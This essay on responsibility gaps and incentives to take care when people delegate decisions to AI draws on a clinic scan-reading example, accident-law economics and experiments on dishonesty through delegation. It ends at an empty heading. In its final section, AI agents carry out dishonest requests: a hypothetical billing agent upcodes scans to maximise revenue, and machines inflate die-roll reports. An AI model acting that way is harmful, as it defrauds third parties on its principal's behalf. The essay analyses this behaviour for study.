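# Responsibility gaps and incentives to take care when people delegate decisions to AI

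## Who takes part in an AI-assisted decision, and what responsibility and care mean

A responsibility gap occurs when an artificial intelligence (AI) system causes harm and it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for it. Philosophers disagree about whether such gaps exist. Lawyers and economists ask who has a reason to prevent harm when an AI system makes or shapes a decision, and whether that reason is strong enough. The two questions are related because people who expect neither to be blamed nor to pay for a bad outcome may put less effort into avoiding it. However, the answers do not always match. For example, a company sometimes pays for harm that was nobody's fault, and an employee is sometimes blamed for harm she had no real chance of stopping.

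### The decision chain

Most AI-assisted decisions depend on the choices of more than one person. A decision chain is all the people and organisations whose choices shape such a decision, from building the system to acting on its output. The chain can be long, especially for AI agents, which are AI systems that pursue a goal through a series of actions, using software tools, with little step-by-step instruction. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) lists eight participants for agents: the data supplier, the model supplier, the tool supplier, the application builder, the deployer, the people who supervise the agent, their organisation, and the agent itself.

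Suppose a clinic uses an AI system to read scans. The developer is the software company that built and trained the system, which included choosing the training images, running the tests and writing the instructions for use. The clinic is the operator, the organisation that uses the system in its own service (statutes often say "deployer"). It decides which scanners to connect, how many scans a physician reads in an hour, and whether anybody audits the results. The physician is the user, because she relies on the system's output, and also the reviewer, because her job includes checking that output and she can override it. The patient makes none of these choices but bears the harm if the system misses a tumour and nobody catches the mistake.

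### Three degrees of delegation

What the physician can do about a missed tumour depends on how much of the decision the clinic has handed over.

In the arrangement that delegates least to AI, the system only advises, for example by marking a region of a scan or suggesting a diagnosis, and a person decides. NDTV's *British Health Experts Are Using AI To Spot Lung Cancer Early* describes roughly this arrangement at Kettering General Hospital in England, where an AI tool analyses the scan and the radiology team then judges whether it needs further investigation.

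A clinic delegates more when the system acts after approval, meaning that the system prepares the decision and a person's signature puts it into effect. The software a2z-Drafter, from a2z Radiology AI, comes close to this. It looks for 182 findings on CT scans, and a hospital's reporting system can turn its list into a draft report for the radiologist to review. The company says the physician still reviews the complete study independently and remains responsible for the diagnosis. If physicians do that, the draft is little more than advice, but if they read the draft first and then only glance at the scan, they are in practice approving the system's report, whatever the instructions require.

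An AI system acts alone when its output takes effect without anyone reviewing it. In September 2026 the Berlin company Vara announced a CE certificate, which a medical device needs for sale in the European Union, for software that reports clearly normal screening mammograms with no radiologist reading them. At least one radiologist still reads every other examination, so the degree of delegation varies between patients in the same programme. Constantin (2026), in *Vara wins world's first CE mark for autonomous breast AI*, contrasts this with the computer-aided detection tools sold since the early 2000s, which run alongside a doctor's own reading and mark regions for the doctor to inspect. A separate monitoring system returns a site to full radiologist reading when the site's performance signals go outside their limits. The evidence for autonomous reading is somewhat indirect. Vara cites a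 study of 461,818 women as an important part of its evidence, and Constantin points out that the company's headline study tested a different mode of use.

The law can forbid AI from deciding alone. Nash, Vaz and colleagues (2026) explain in *Autonomous reporting of ‘normal’ chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* that British regulations on medical radiation require a human to sign every report, so autonomous reporting is currently unlawful there.

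*TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) gives a short history of finer scales, beginning with the ten levels that Sheridan and Verplank devised for remote-controlled undersea work. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each named for the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. (Its "operator" is a user who directs the work personally, a different sense from the clinic's.) The agent contacts an approver only when it gets stuck or needs a password or approval for a consequential action. An observer can only read the activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

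More importantly, Feng and colleagues claim that the level is a design decision. The same model with the same tools can run at any of the five levels, so using a capable system does not force anyone to delegate more. People in the chain, usually the developer and the operator, make that choice. Feng and colleagues also worry about approvers who stop paying attention and sign whatever comes. A clinic where that happens has in effect delegated more than it meant to.

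### Four senses of responsibility

Suppose the system marks a scan as normal, the physician agrees, and the patient learns a year later that the scan showed a tumour. The developer had trained the system mostly on images from newer scanners, and the clinic's scanner is old. Asking who is responsible can mean at least four things: who caused the harm, who deserves blame for it, who owes compensation, and who has a duty to prevent harm in future. *Unravelling Responsibility for AI* (Porter, Ryan and colleagues, 2023) takes these four meanings from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart.

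Causing the harm is the easiest test to meet. Porter and colleagues count a party as a cause if its conduct was a necessary part of some set of conditions that together sufficed for the outcome, even if it was not the main cause. By that test the developer, the clinic, the physician and the AI system all caused the late diagnosis. Lauwaert and Oimann, in *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies*, give an example without AI, the ferry *Herald of Free Enterprise*, which capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. One crew member had left the doors open, another had not checked them, and the designers had built an unstable ship with no light on the bridge to warn the captain.

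A person can cause harm without deserving blame for it. In another of their examples, a scientist is carrying a glass tube of poison through a laboratory when a fly gets in her eye, she stumbles, and her colleagues die. She caused the deaths, but few people would condemn her unless she had dropped the tube on purpose. Porter and colleagues give three conditions for blame that the stumbling scientist doesn't meet: a person must have been able in practice to act otherwise, must have been in a position to foresee the consequences, and must have fallen short of a duty or of the care that people generally owe each other. Blame also comes in degrees. If the clinic gave the physician two minutes per scan and nobody told her about the old scanner, she is a cause of the harm but deserves little blame. A manager who knew about the scanner and still set the two-minute limit deserves much more.

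Whether a party owes compensation is a legal question, separate from whether it deserves blame. Under negligence, a party pays for harm it caused only if it took less care than the law required, while under strict liability it pays even if it was careful. So a developer that tested its system as well as anybody could reasonably ask may still owe the patient money, and the clinic, as employer, may have to pay for the physician's mistake even when its own management did nothing wrong. Conversely, the manager who ignored the scanner problem deserves blame even in a year when, by luck, the system misses nothing, but no compensation is owed because nobody was harmed.

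The question of who pays is still open for real imaging software. Nash and colleagues report that the instructions for commercial radiology products typically make the health professional responsible for every resulting decision. They find it hard to see how that could apply when no professional has looked at the image. In that case, some commentators would hold the manufacturer responsible, and others the hospital.

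A duty to prevent harm concerns the future, and it can fall on someone who is not responsible in any of the other senses. An engineer who joined the developer last month did not cause the missed tumour, deserves no blame and owes the patient nothing, but if her job is to maintain the system, she now has a duty to fix it. Such duties come with a role, and an organisation can assign them badly. Porter and colleagues ask that a duty be clear, suited to its context, achievable with the support available, and free of conflict with the person's other duties. "Check every scan thoroughly" is not achievable for a physician with two minutes per scan. Lauwaert and Oimann link duty and blame more closely, since on their account anyone who neglects the duties of a role becomes a candidate for disapproval. I do not think the two views are far apart, because a candidate for disapproval may still have a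 good excuse, such as having only two minutes per scan.

Only some of these headings apply to the AI system. Porter and colleagues accept that it can cause harm and be given tasks. They deny that it can have duties, owe money or deserve blame, because no legal system treats it as a person and because, in their view, it cannot choose to act otherwise than it does. Blame and compensation can therefore fall only on people and organisations. The dispute over responsibility gaps is about whether there is always someone to blame. Lauwaert and Oimann stress that people still have causal responsibility and duties either way.

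### Care and moral hazard

Care is anything a party does, at a cost to itself, that makes harm less likely or less severe. The developer takes care when it tests the system on images from old scanners as well as new ones. The clinic takes care when it pays for enough of the physician's time for her to study the scan herself. Both spend money now to guard against a harm that may never happen and that would fall on the patient.

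Economists compare the two sides using the expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. In an example from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002), a risk-neutral person treats a 10% chance of owing $100,000 as equal to a certain payment of $10,000. Someone who dislikes risk would fear the gamble more than the certain payment, so the expected loss may understate how strongly a large possible bill motivates people.

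The basic condition is then short. A party takes care when the expected loss it avoids for itself exceeds the cost of the care. In symbols, let h be the harm, s the share of it that the party bears, p the chance of harm without care, q the chance with care, and c the cost of care. The party takes care when

s × (p − q) × h > c.

How much care an injurer takes depends on s, the share of the loss he bears. In a worked example of Shavell's, an accident causes a loss of 100. Its probability is 15% if the injurer takes no care, 10% with moderate care, which costs 3, and 8% with high care, which costs 6. Moderate care lowers the expected loss by 5 for a cost of 3. High care lowers it by only 2 more for another 3, so moderate care is best overall, even though high care is safer. An injurer who bears the whole loss takes moderate care, while one who bears none of it takes no care, since care would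 cost him something and save him nothing. If an injurer bears half the loss, moderate care saves him 2.5 and still costs 3, so he takes no care, even though moderate care is just as worthwhile for everyone taken together as before.

This is moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears part of the loss. It is typically worse when the loss falls entirely on other people. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) explains that an accident to oneself also brings harms that money does not cover, such as pain, so some reason for care always remains. The developer of a scan-reading system, by contrast, does not suffer the patient's illness. Conscience and professional pride may still give the developer some reason to take care, and Shavell allows that people's well-being can depend on altruism and fairness as much as on money. He usually leaves fairness out of the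 models for convenience, and the calculations below also omit it.

### The clinic in numbers

The figures in this example are fictional and chosen to keep the sums easy. A missed tumour causes $100,000 of harm. Developer testing and clinic checking cost $2,500 each. The physician does the checking, but the clinic pays for her time, so they count as one party in the calculations. The chance of harm is 10% if neither the developer nor the clinic takes care, 6% if only one does, and 2% if both do.

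In *Liability for Accidents*, Shavell (2005) uses total social cost as the measure, which is everyone's spending on care plus the expected harm. For accidents where both an injurer and a victim can lower the risk, such as a driver and a pedestrian, the total is x + y + p(x, y)h. Here x and y are the two parties' spending on care, and p(x, y) is the resulting chance of a harm of size h. In the clinic the two parties are organisations, and the patient can do nothing to lower the risk, but the sum has the same form.

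| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | $0 | 10% | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| One of the two | $2,500 | 6% | $6,000 | $8,500 |
| Both | $5,000 | 2% | $2,000 | $7,000 |

The developer should test and the clinic should check, because each further party that takes care spends $2,500 and removes four percentage points of risk, worth $4,000. The total cost of care and expected harm is lowest, at $7,000, when both do so. Leaving the job to the one party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider" of early writing on accident law, would be a mistake here. Shavell notes that this idea assumes that either party's care is enough by itself to prevent the accident. In the clinic, testing without checking leaves a 6% chance of harm, and so does checking without testing.

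## When nobody can fairly be blamed for what an AI system does

It is easy to blame a clinic manager for a missed tumour if he knew the scanner was old and still allowed physicians only two minutes per scan. Assigning blame is harder when everyone in the decision chain behaved reasonably and nobody could have predicted the mistake. The philosopher Andreas Matthias argued in 2004 that machines that learn would produce more and more such cases.

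### Matthias's argument

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, uses conditions for blame much like those of Porter and colleagues. A person must have known the relevant facts and been able to choose differently in light of them. People who make or use ordinary machines usually meet these conditions, because the maker specifies how the machine behaves and an operator who follows the manual can predict the results. If a candle burns normally and sets the house on fire, the owner is responsible, but if it explodes, the maker is, because no owner would expect that. Occasionally nobody is responsible. Suppose a technician on Earth steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with every radio signal delayed by 20 minutes, and the vehicle falls into a hole. Matthias thinks that nobody would blame the technician or anyone else, and that society bears the loss.

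He next claims that learning machines take control away from both the operator and the maker. Suppose the Mars vehicle steers itself. It stores pictures of the ground it has crossed, notes how difficult each stretch was, and avoids ground that looks difficult, but it still falls into a hole. The operator gave no command, and the programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the fatal decision depended on data the vehicle gathered after landing.

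Matthias supports this with a short history of programming. A programmer who writes every line of a program can inspect and correct it. A neural network stores what it has learned as numerical weights that nobody can read directly, so its maker finds out how it behaves only by testing it. In reinforcement learning, a system learns by trial and error, so mistakes are part of the method. An elevator system that adapts to the traffic in an office tower has to try bad schedules to find good ones. If it keeps learning after installation, earlier test results may no longer describe how it behaves.

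Matthias argues that the obvious solution, having a person check each decision, won't work for many machines because no suitable person exists. He discusses a system that looks for lung cancer cells in biopsy images and is meant for rural areas without a senior pathologist. A hospital with an expert to check the system's diagnoses would not need it. Other machines are too fast for a supervisor or have information that the supervisor lacks.

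He concludes that for a growing class of machine actions nobody has enough control to be responsible, so society must either give up learning machines, which he considers unrealistic, or accept harms for which it would be unjust to blame anyone. In his footnotes he treats moral and legal responsibility together, so he means the conclusion to cover liability as well as blame. He also uses them to answer an important objection, that makers can predict their machines statistically. He writes that knowing that 97% of elevators run close to their optimum is no guarantee against errors, and so does not help to settle who is responsible.

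### Autonomous weapons

*Killer Robots* (Sparrow, 2007) asks who should be held responsible when an autonomous weapon does something that would normally count as a war crime. It considers the designers, the officer who ordered the weapon's use, and the machine, and rules out all three in a passage quoted in *How to Plug the Robot Responsibility Gap* (Danaher, 2017). The more autonomous the weapon, the less fair it is to blame those who designed it or sent it out. Nobody can punish a machine, so holding it responsible achieves nothing. An army could still insist that the officer answer for the weapon, but she would then sometimes bear full responsibility for acts she could not control.

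Matthias expected people to keep using learning machines, but Sparrow concludes that armies should not use autonomous weapons, because he thinks a just war requires that somebody be responsible for what happens in it. That requirement is an additional moral premise, and it is much more plausible for a massacre than for an elevator that keeps an executive waiting. Schulzke, in *Autonomous weapons and distributed responsibility*, rejects Sparrow's conclusion for a different reason. He argues that the military chain of command already spreads responsibility over several people and can do so for autonomous weapons too.

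### Four gaps

Matthias and Sparrow focus mostly on blame. In *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence*, Santoni de Sio and Mecacci (2021) distinguish four kinds of responsibility that can be missing.

A culpability gap arises when the people involved have a good excuse, so nobody can fairly be blamed. An automated car may depend on its driver, a carmaker, a software supplier, other drivers who supply data, a standards agency and a traffic authority. When it crashes, each of them may truthfully say that they could not have predicted or prevented it.

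In a moral accountability gap, people cannot explain their own decisions to others. A physician who adopts an AI system's diagnosis may be unable to tell her patient the reasons for it. A public accountability gap arises when officials cannot give citizens the explanations they owe them. When software replaces case workers, much of their discretion passes to programmers and data analysts, who often work for private contractors that voters cannot question. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci mention contractors for some American welfare systems who could not or would not explain the systems' mistakes.

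The active responsibility gap arises when people are unaware of their duties to prevent harm, or lack the ability or will to fulfil them. For example, a manager at an IT company may sincerely believe that her products benefit the public and that limiting their bad effects is not her job.

All four responsibility gaps are related to care, in different ways. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci claim that people who can legitimately escape blame have less incentive to prevent wrongdoing. They also expect people who may have to explain themselves to think harder about consequences, which can happen without any blame. A physician who knows that her patient will ask her to explain a diagnosis has a reason to look at the scan herself. An active responsibility gap is itself a lack of care, or of the motivation for it, so it is more a result of weak incentives than a cause of them.

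Their list has no separate item for compensation, because they treat it as one of the things that blame helps victims get. A European Commission report on autonomous vehicles, which Danaher (2022) summarises in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, does list a separate compensation gap, where nobody pays damages. Separating compensation from blame is better for analysing incentives, since a party can pay without being to blame.

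### The people who chose the risk

Matthias's claim about unpredictability is strongest for systems that keep learning while in use. If a developer freezes its scan-reading system before sale, it can test the exact version that the clinic will run. Testing will not reveal every mistake, but it gives an error rate. A developer who knows that the system misses a few tumours in every hundred knows that some patients will come to harm, though not which ones. Matthias dismisses this kind of statistical knowledge, but it seems to be enough to blame someone for taking a risk. People blame a drunk driver for the risk he takes even though he doesn't know which pedestrian he will hit, or whether he will hit one at all.

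Several critics trace blame back to the choice of risk. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp argue in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023) that there are no responsibility gaps. In their view, some harms are blameless, and where blame is appropriate, it falls indirectly on designers, engineers, manufacturers or regulators. The deciding question for them is whether the machine's level of risk was morally acceptable. Sven Nyholm, as reported by Danaher, compares the people behind a machine to supervisors, who can be responsible for subordinates without controlling their every movement.

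Simpson and Müller, two other critics, accept that culpability gaps exist but deny that they are new or troubling. Bridges sometimes collapse even though the engineers took every reasonable precaution, and people accept this. Simpson and Müller would accept AI on similar terms if it lowers overall risk, minimises the risk to each person, and fails as rarely as is technically feasible. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that this comes close to assuming the answer, because engineers have settled standards of reasonable care for bridges, and the dispute is about whether anyone can set such standards for AI. The objection seems right for new kinds of system, though it should weaken as testing standards develop.

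The size of the gap also depends on when ignorance excuses people from blame. Goetze (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, notes that moral philosophers disagree about when a person ought to have known better. Michael Zimmerman holds that people are to blame for their ignorance only if it results from an earlier act they knew was wrong. George Sher thinks they can also be to blame for ignorance that arises from their own traits and habits of mind. Suppose an engineer never thinks of testing on old scanners. She may well be to blame on Sher's view, but on Zimmerman's she is not unless she once skipped a step she knew she should take. Zimmerman's account therefore implies many more gaps in AI development than Sher's.

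Part of the disagreement is about the word "gap". Daniel Tigard argues, in Danaher's summary, that there is no gap if someone is a fitting target of blame, and that if nobody is, the demand for somebody to blame was mistaken and nothing is missing. This settles the matter by definition, and it would not reassure a patient who wants to know whether better testing would have found her tumour. *What responsibility gaps are and what they should be* (2025) treats the concept as defective and proposes replacing it with two narrower ones, one about knowledge and one about control.

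### Taking responsibility without being to blame

A commander cannot close the gap by agreeing in advance to take the blame for anything her autonomous weapons do, because blame implies a fault. If she did nothing wrong, her promise does not make it fitting to resent her, and if she did, she is to blame with or without the promise. She can still volunteer to answer for the harm by explaining what happened, hearing the victims' complaints and helping to put things right.

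Goetze goes further and argues that computing professionals are obliged to do something like this, though he accepts that they are often not to blame for what an autonomous system does. He compares their position to vicarious responsibility, where one person has to answer in some way for another's behaviour, and bases the obligation on the special connection between the professionals' agency and the systems they make. He also complains that without such an obligation they can accept praise for their inventions and still refuse calls to repair the damage.

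Goetze's argument also bears on incentives, although it does not depend on them. The philosopher Daniel Dennett has argued that people who take responsibility even for their accidents gain more control and have fewer accidents later. *A way forward for responsibility in the age of AI* (Gogoshin, 2024) discusses this view among several theories of what holding people responsible achieves. If Dennett is right, a developer who has to explain each missed tumour will learn more about its system than one who is merely cleared of blame. But this only helps if the developer accepts the obligation to explain, and one inclined to shirk may not.

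### Gaps that may be welcome

Danaher defends some responsibility gaps because they can help people deal with what he calls tragic choices, in which moral obligations conflict and no decision satisfies all of them. For example, a physician with an 80-year-old patient and a 50-year-old patient may be able to save only one, and she has to live with failing the other. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice was not really tragic, by passing it to somebody else, or by making it and bearing the psychological burden. Passing the choice to another person only moves the burden, but passing it to a machine that cannot feel guilt may remove some of the burden, though only if people do not then look for a human to blame for the machine's choice.

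Danaher limits the claim to some cases, and he recognises the worry that people will use machines to shirk their duties. A missed tumour on an old scanner falls outside those cases because it involves no tragic conflict. Testing the system on old scanners would have wronged nobody and would only have cost money. Even in the triage case, where the machine relieves the physician of choosing between two patients, people still have a duty to check that it has both patients' records right. Danaher's argument gives some reason to spare people guilt over the choice, but hardly any to excuse carelessness in preparing for it.

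### Committees and many hands

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci point out that the culpability gap is older than learning machines. Bureaucracies and companies have long produced outcomes to which many people contributed a little and for which no single person seems blameworthy. Political theorists call this the problem of many hands. A voting procedure can produce such an outcome even when only three people vote and all of them vote honestly.

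Suppose three members of a clinic's committee must decide whether to install a scan-reading system. The rules allow it only if the system is accurate on the clinic's scanner, the physicians have time to check its output, and patient data are safe. The committee takes a majority vote on each condition.

| Member | Accurate on this scanner? | Time to check? | Data safe? | Member's own conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
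| Anna | No | Yes | Yes | Do not install |
| Ben | Yes | No | Yes | Do not install |
| Clara | Yes | Yes | No | Do not install |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | Install |

Each condition passes by two votes to one, so the clinic installs a system that all three members think it should reject. This is a version of the discursive dilemma. The system may then miss a tumour because of the old scanner. Anna warned the others about the scanner. Ben and Clara were wrong about it, but they too believed that the clinic should not install the system. Any of them could have blocked the installation by changing one "yes" to "no", but only by giving an answer they believed to be false. And if they vote at the same time, nobody can be sure of blocking it, because the other two might vote "yes" on everything.

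Jiang and Naumov (2025) report in *Higher-Order Responsibility* that Braham and van Hees proved that if a procedure like this one leaves no responsibility gap and avoids what they call fragmentation of responsibility, it must be a dictatorship, in which one person decides for the group.

Jiang and Naumov propose a way to find a responsible person when people act one after another. They count an agent as responsible for a bad outcome if the agent had an action that would have prevented it no matter what the others did afterwards. Suppose 15 kg of a pollutant kills the fish in a river and two factories hold 20 kg each. Factory A decides first, factory B sees what A did, and both dump. A could not guarantee that the fish would live, because B might have dumped anyway, and B could not save them, because A had already dumped. So neither factory is responsible for the dead fish. But if A had held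 back, B could have saved the fish, and would have been responsible for their deaths if it had dumped. A is therefore responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible, which Jiang and Naumov call second-order responsibility.

They prove that if n agents each act once, in turn, and there was some way to avoid the outcome, then at least one agent is responsible at some order no higher than n. Higher-order responsibility therefore picks out individuals, whereas blaming the smallest group that could have prevented the harm together lets its members all blame each other.

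The theorem offers limited reassurance. If Anna, Ben and Clara vote in turn and in public, Ben could have stopped the installation by agreeing with Anna about the scanner, and Clara could have stopped it by siding with either of them. Both are responsible under the formal definition, though they answered honestly. The model also leaves out chance and ignorance, since every agent knows the earlier actions and what each combination of actions will cause. It therefore addresses the problem of many hands but not Matthias's problem of unforeseeable behaviour.

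Jiang and Naumov mention a conference paper that no one reviews. The reviewer is responsible if the chair assigned one, and otherwise the chair is responsible for not assigning one. Similarly, a clinic may switch on an AI system without giving anyone the job of auditing its results. Perhaps no one is then to blame for a particular missed tumour, but whoever should have appointed an auditor is responsible for not doing so.

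### From no blame to no care

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci write that people who can avoid blame will "arguably" have weaker incentives to work for safety. They offer this as an argument, without measurements. A stronger version of the worry is that when nobody can fairly be blamed for a harm, nobody expects to suffer for it, so nobody has a reason to take care.

The blunt version of the argument fails because people can be penalized even when blaming them would be unfair. People sometimes blame those who do not deserve it, and the human nearest the machine is an obvious target (Madeleine Elish's "moral crumple zone"). More importantly, a penalty can be justified without anyone deserving it. Gogoshin reports Peter Königs's 2022 point that legal sanctions can have purely forward-looking justifications. A state may impose a charge to influence what people do next, without claiming that the person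 who pays did anything wrong. Strict liability is the familiar example. Matthias himself later moved towards separating the question of blame from that of penalties, and his *From coder to creator* (2009) proposes five criteria for a purely legal kind of responsibility.

The clinic example shows the difference. If the clinic checks, testing costs the developer $2,500 and lowers the chance of a missed tumour from 6% to 2%. In the first case, no court awards compensation, so the developer's only penalty is losing $100,000 of business whenever customers blame it for a missed tumour after it skipped testing.

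- If customers never accept its excuses, skipping the test costs the developer $6,000 on average, so it tests.
- If they accept its excuses half the time, skipping the test costs $3,000, and testing still pays.
- If they accept them three times out of four, skipping the test costs only $1,500, and the developer stops testing.

So a partial gap need not remove the incentive to test, although in this example it does once the developer's excuses succeed more than about 58% of the time. If the developer instead owes $100,000 for every missed tumour, regardless of fault, testing saves the developer more money than it costs, however good its excuses are.

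According to Champagne's *"Responsibility" Plus "Gap" Equals "Problem"*, Königs holds that responsibility gaps exist but need not be a problem. Champagne thinks this makes no sense, because calling something a responsibility gap already implies that it should bother people. That objection is about attitudes and does not undermine the point about sanctions. A victim may reasonably feel that something is missing even when the developer has every financial reason to be careful.

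The worry remains wherever such a penalty reaches no one. In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) point out that an owner may escape liability by arguing that it neither controlled nor foresaw what its AI agent did. The owner then keeps the profits while outsiders carry the risk, and some agents may have no traceable owner. They look to older law for remedies. Courts can seize and sell a ship when they cannot reach its owner, and an AI agent could likewise have to hold capital or insurance to cover the damage it does. Very rich owners may also be hard to reach. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people who can afford to ignore the rules.

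Financial charges are also a poor substitute for criminal punishment, which condemns the person punished. An army that paid a fixed sum for each civilian its weapons killed would have a reason to kill fewer, but Sparrow's complaint that no one answers for the killing would still apply. And a charge on a company influences its engineers only if the company passes the pressure on to them, whereas blame can reach them directly. Some of the philosophers Gogoshin reviews think people learn to notice moral reasons partly through other people's resentment and praise. Gogoshin doubts that much of this practice is worth keeping, and cites evidence that blaming people does harm.

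Even where blame is the only penalty, the incentive to take care depends on why a party is blameless. A developer that is excused only if it tests as thoroughly as anyone could reasonably ask has a reason to test. That reason disappears if careless developers are excused too, for example because outsiders cannot tell which of eight participants made the mistake. The effect on incentives is worse still if developers are blamed only for problems they actually foresaw. A developer that never tries its system on an old scanner can then truthfully say it did not know about the problem, while one that runs the test and sells the system anyway cannot.

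## How delegating to AI changes people's willingness to cheat or cause harm

The penalties considered so far, such as lost customers and court awards, come from other people. Most people also pass up some chances to profit from wrongdoing, even when nobody would find out, because they would think worse of themselves. If delegating a task to AI reduces that discomfort, people may do more harm through AI systems even when the law and their customers treat them as before.

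### The moral cost of wrongdoing

The moral cost of a wrong is what a person would give up to avoid seeing herself as dishonest, or appearing dishonest to others. She does wrong when the gain exceeds the moral cost plus whatever she expects to lose if someone catches her. With g for the gain, m for the moral cost and r for the expected penalty, she does it when

g > m + r.

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) argues that delegating to a machine reduces the moral discomfort of cheating if the person can get the result without explicitly telling the machine to cheat. *Tempted to cheat?*, from the Max Planck Institute for Human Development, compares shoplifting with sending a drone into the shop to "get me that item".

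Suppose the clinic from the earlier example also uses an AI agent to bill insurers, and billing a routine scan as a complex one brings in an extra $30. (These figures are also fictional, and nobody audits the bills, so r is zero.) The manager would give up $50 to avoid writing "bill routine scans as complex", so he doesn't write it. He would give up only $20 to avoid telling the agent to maximise revenue, even though he half suspects how it will do so. He therefore sets that goal, and the insurer loses $30, just as it would have from an explicit lie.

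Experiments on this kind of evasion began before modern AI. Many use the dictator game, in which one person decides how to divide money with a recipient who has no say. In *Exploiting moral wiggle room*, Dana, Weber and Kuang (2007) let participants remain uncertain about how their choice would affect the recipient. People behaved more selfishly with this excuse than when the consequences were clear, so some of their apparent generosity was reluctance to be openly unfair. A developer that chooses not to test its system on old scanners has a similar excuse.

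### Delegating to another person

People use human intermediaries in much the same way. Hamman, Loewenstein and Weber (2010), in *Self-Interest through Delegation*, ran three laboratory experiments in which participants repeatedly either decided how much to share with a recipient or hired an agent to decide for them. Recipients received significantly less when agents decided, and in many cases close to nothing. Participants tended to choose the agents who shared the least, which let them keep more without having to tell an agent to share less.

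Köbis and colleagues found the same pattern with machines in a supplementary study, where participants chose an agent after seeing how it had reported past die rolls. Participants preferred dishonest agents, whether human or machine, and were more likely to choose a fully dishonest agent if it was a machine.

Delegation can also lower the expected penalty. In *Shifting the Blame* (Bartling and Fischbacher 2012), one participant could choose between a fair and an unfair division or pass the choice to somebody else, and the people who lost out could then punish the others. When the delegate chose the unfair division, they mainly punished the delegate, so delegating was a good way to avoid punishment. *Hiding Behind Machines* (Feier, Gogoll and Uhl 2022) compared human and machine delegates and found that decision-makers escaped punishment more easily when they delegated to a machine than to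 a person.

People who delegate are not necessarily more selfish than those who don't. In *Self-selecting into being a dictator* (Ezquerra Guerra and Kujal, 2020), participants chose whether to delegate, and those who kept the decision gave less than the agents did. Perhaps people who are comfortable being selfish don't need an agent to do it for them. Any comparison between delegators and non-delegators therefore has to account for the possibility that the two groups already differ.

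### Cheating at dice through a machine

Köbis and colleagues ran 13 experiments in four main studies, with more than 8,000 participants. The first two studies used the die-roll task, in which participants see a die roll, report the result and earn more for reporting higher numbers. Earlier research has linked cheating on this task to fare-dodging, misconduct at school and deceptive sales practices.

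In this version, participants earned one cent per point over ten rolls. Everyone saw the same rolls, which totaled 35, so an honest report paid 35 cents. Reporting ten sixes paid 60 cents, so the most anyone could gain by cheating was 25 cents.

Study 1 randomly assigned 597 Americans to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine through one of three interfaces. The machine was a simple algorithm rather than a language model, and it followed the instructions.

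| Interface | What the participant did | Share honest | 95% interval, study 1 | 95% interval, study 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Reported each roll personally | About 95% | 90–98% | 93–99% |
| Explicit rules | Wrote which number to report for each possible roll | About 75% | 67–81% | 67–84% |
| Training data | Picked one of three sets of examples: honest, sometimes inflated, or always six | About 50% | 43–60% | 37–58% |
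| Goal | Set a dial with seven positions, from "maximize accuracy" to "maximize profit" | About 15% | 8–19% | 10–25% |

Study 2 repeated the experiment with 801 people, but those offered a machine could choose to report the rolls themselves. Its figures for the three interfaces cover only the people who chose to delegate. Honesty was almost the same as in study 1, so the results probably don't depend on forcing people to use a machine.

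The researchers had expected more people to delegate when the interface was vaguer, but about half delegated with each interface. If participants had delegated to get cover for cheating, more of them should have done so with the dial than with the explicit rules. It seems more likely that they delegated for other reasons, such as avoiding a dull task, and then took advantage of the vagueness.

Carelessness cannot fully explain why only 15% of this group counted as honest, although random dial settings would have produced a similar figure. Participants counted as honest only if they set the dial to "maximize accuracy", and even one notch towards profit made them partial cheats. A random setting would have landed on "maximize accuracy" one time in seven, or 14% of the time. But according to the Max Planck Institute for Human Development's summary, *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can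 increase dishonest behavior*, between a third and a half of the dishonest participants in this group turned the dial all the way to profit, whereas random settings would have put only about a sixth of them there. The main findings also held when Köbis and colleagues analysed the reported numbers instead of the categories, and when they changed the labels on the dial.

The drop in honesty under explicit rules, from 95% to 75%, is harder to explain, and the researchers had not anticipated it. A rule such as "if the die shows 2, report 6" gives the person who writes it no deniability. People may be more willing to cheat when they are removed from the act, even if their instruction is explicit. They may also find it easier to write one dishonest rule than to lie again on each roll.

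The experiments show what people did more clearly than why they did it. Köbis and colleagues asked participants about guilt, responsibility and other feelings, and found no clear pattern in the answers. The dial may also have worked as permission, since a person who sees a setting marked "maximize profit" could reasonably think the people running the task consider it acceptable. Cheating would then rise even if no one needed an excuse.

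### Asking in plain words

Most people now instruct AI systems in ordinary language, as they do each other. Study 3 used this similarity to separate the effect of delegating from the effect of delegating to a machine. Each of 390 participants reported die rolls personally and wrote instructions for both a human agent and a chatbot. They then stated which numbers they had wanted each agent to report.

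About 25% of the instructions asked for some cheating, according to the participants who wrote them. That was roughly as many as with explicit rules and far fewer than with the dial. There was no evidence that people asked machines to cheat more than they asked humans to. Independent readers also saw no difference between instructions to machines and instructions to humans, but they classed 40% of all instructions as dishonest. Some writers may have understated how much cheating they wanted, or the readers may have been too suspicious.

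Natural language did not encourage cheating as much as the vaguer interfaces did, even though it allows people to be just as vague. Perhaps composing a request, unlike turning a dial, makes people decide what they are asking for.

Köbis and colleagues then tried a tax game that was closer to real life. Participants earned money by sorting numbers and had to report their income, which was taxed at 35%, with the tax going to the Red Cross. On average, they wanted human agents to declare 85.0% of their income and machines to declare 82.9%. Independent readers again saw no difference in the instructions. Two percentage points could be a lot of money across a whole tax system, but the effect is small next to the 80-point drop in honesty between reporting personally and setting the dial.

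### Who carries out the request

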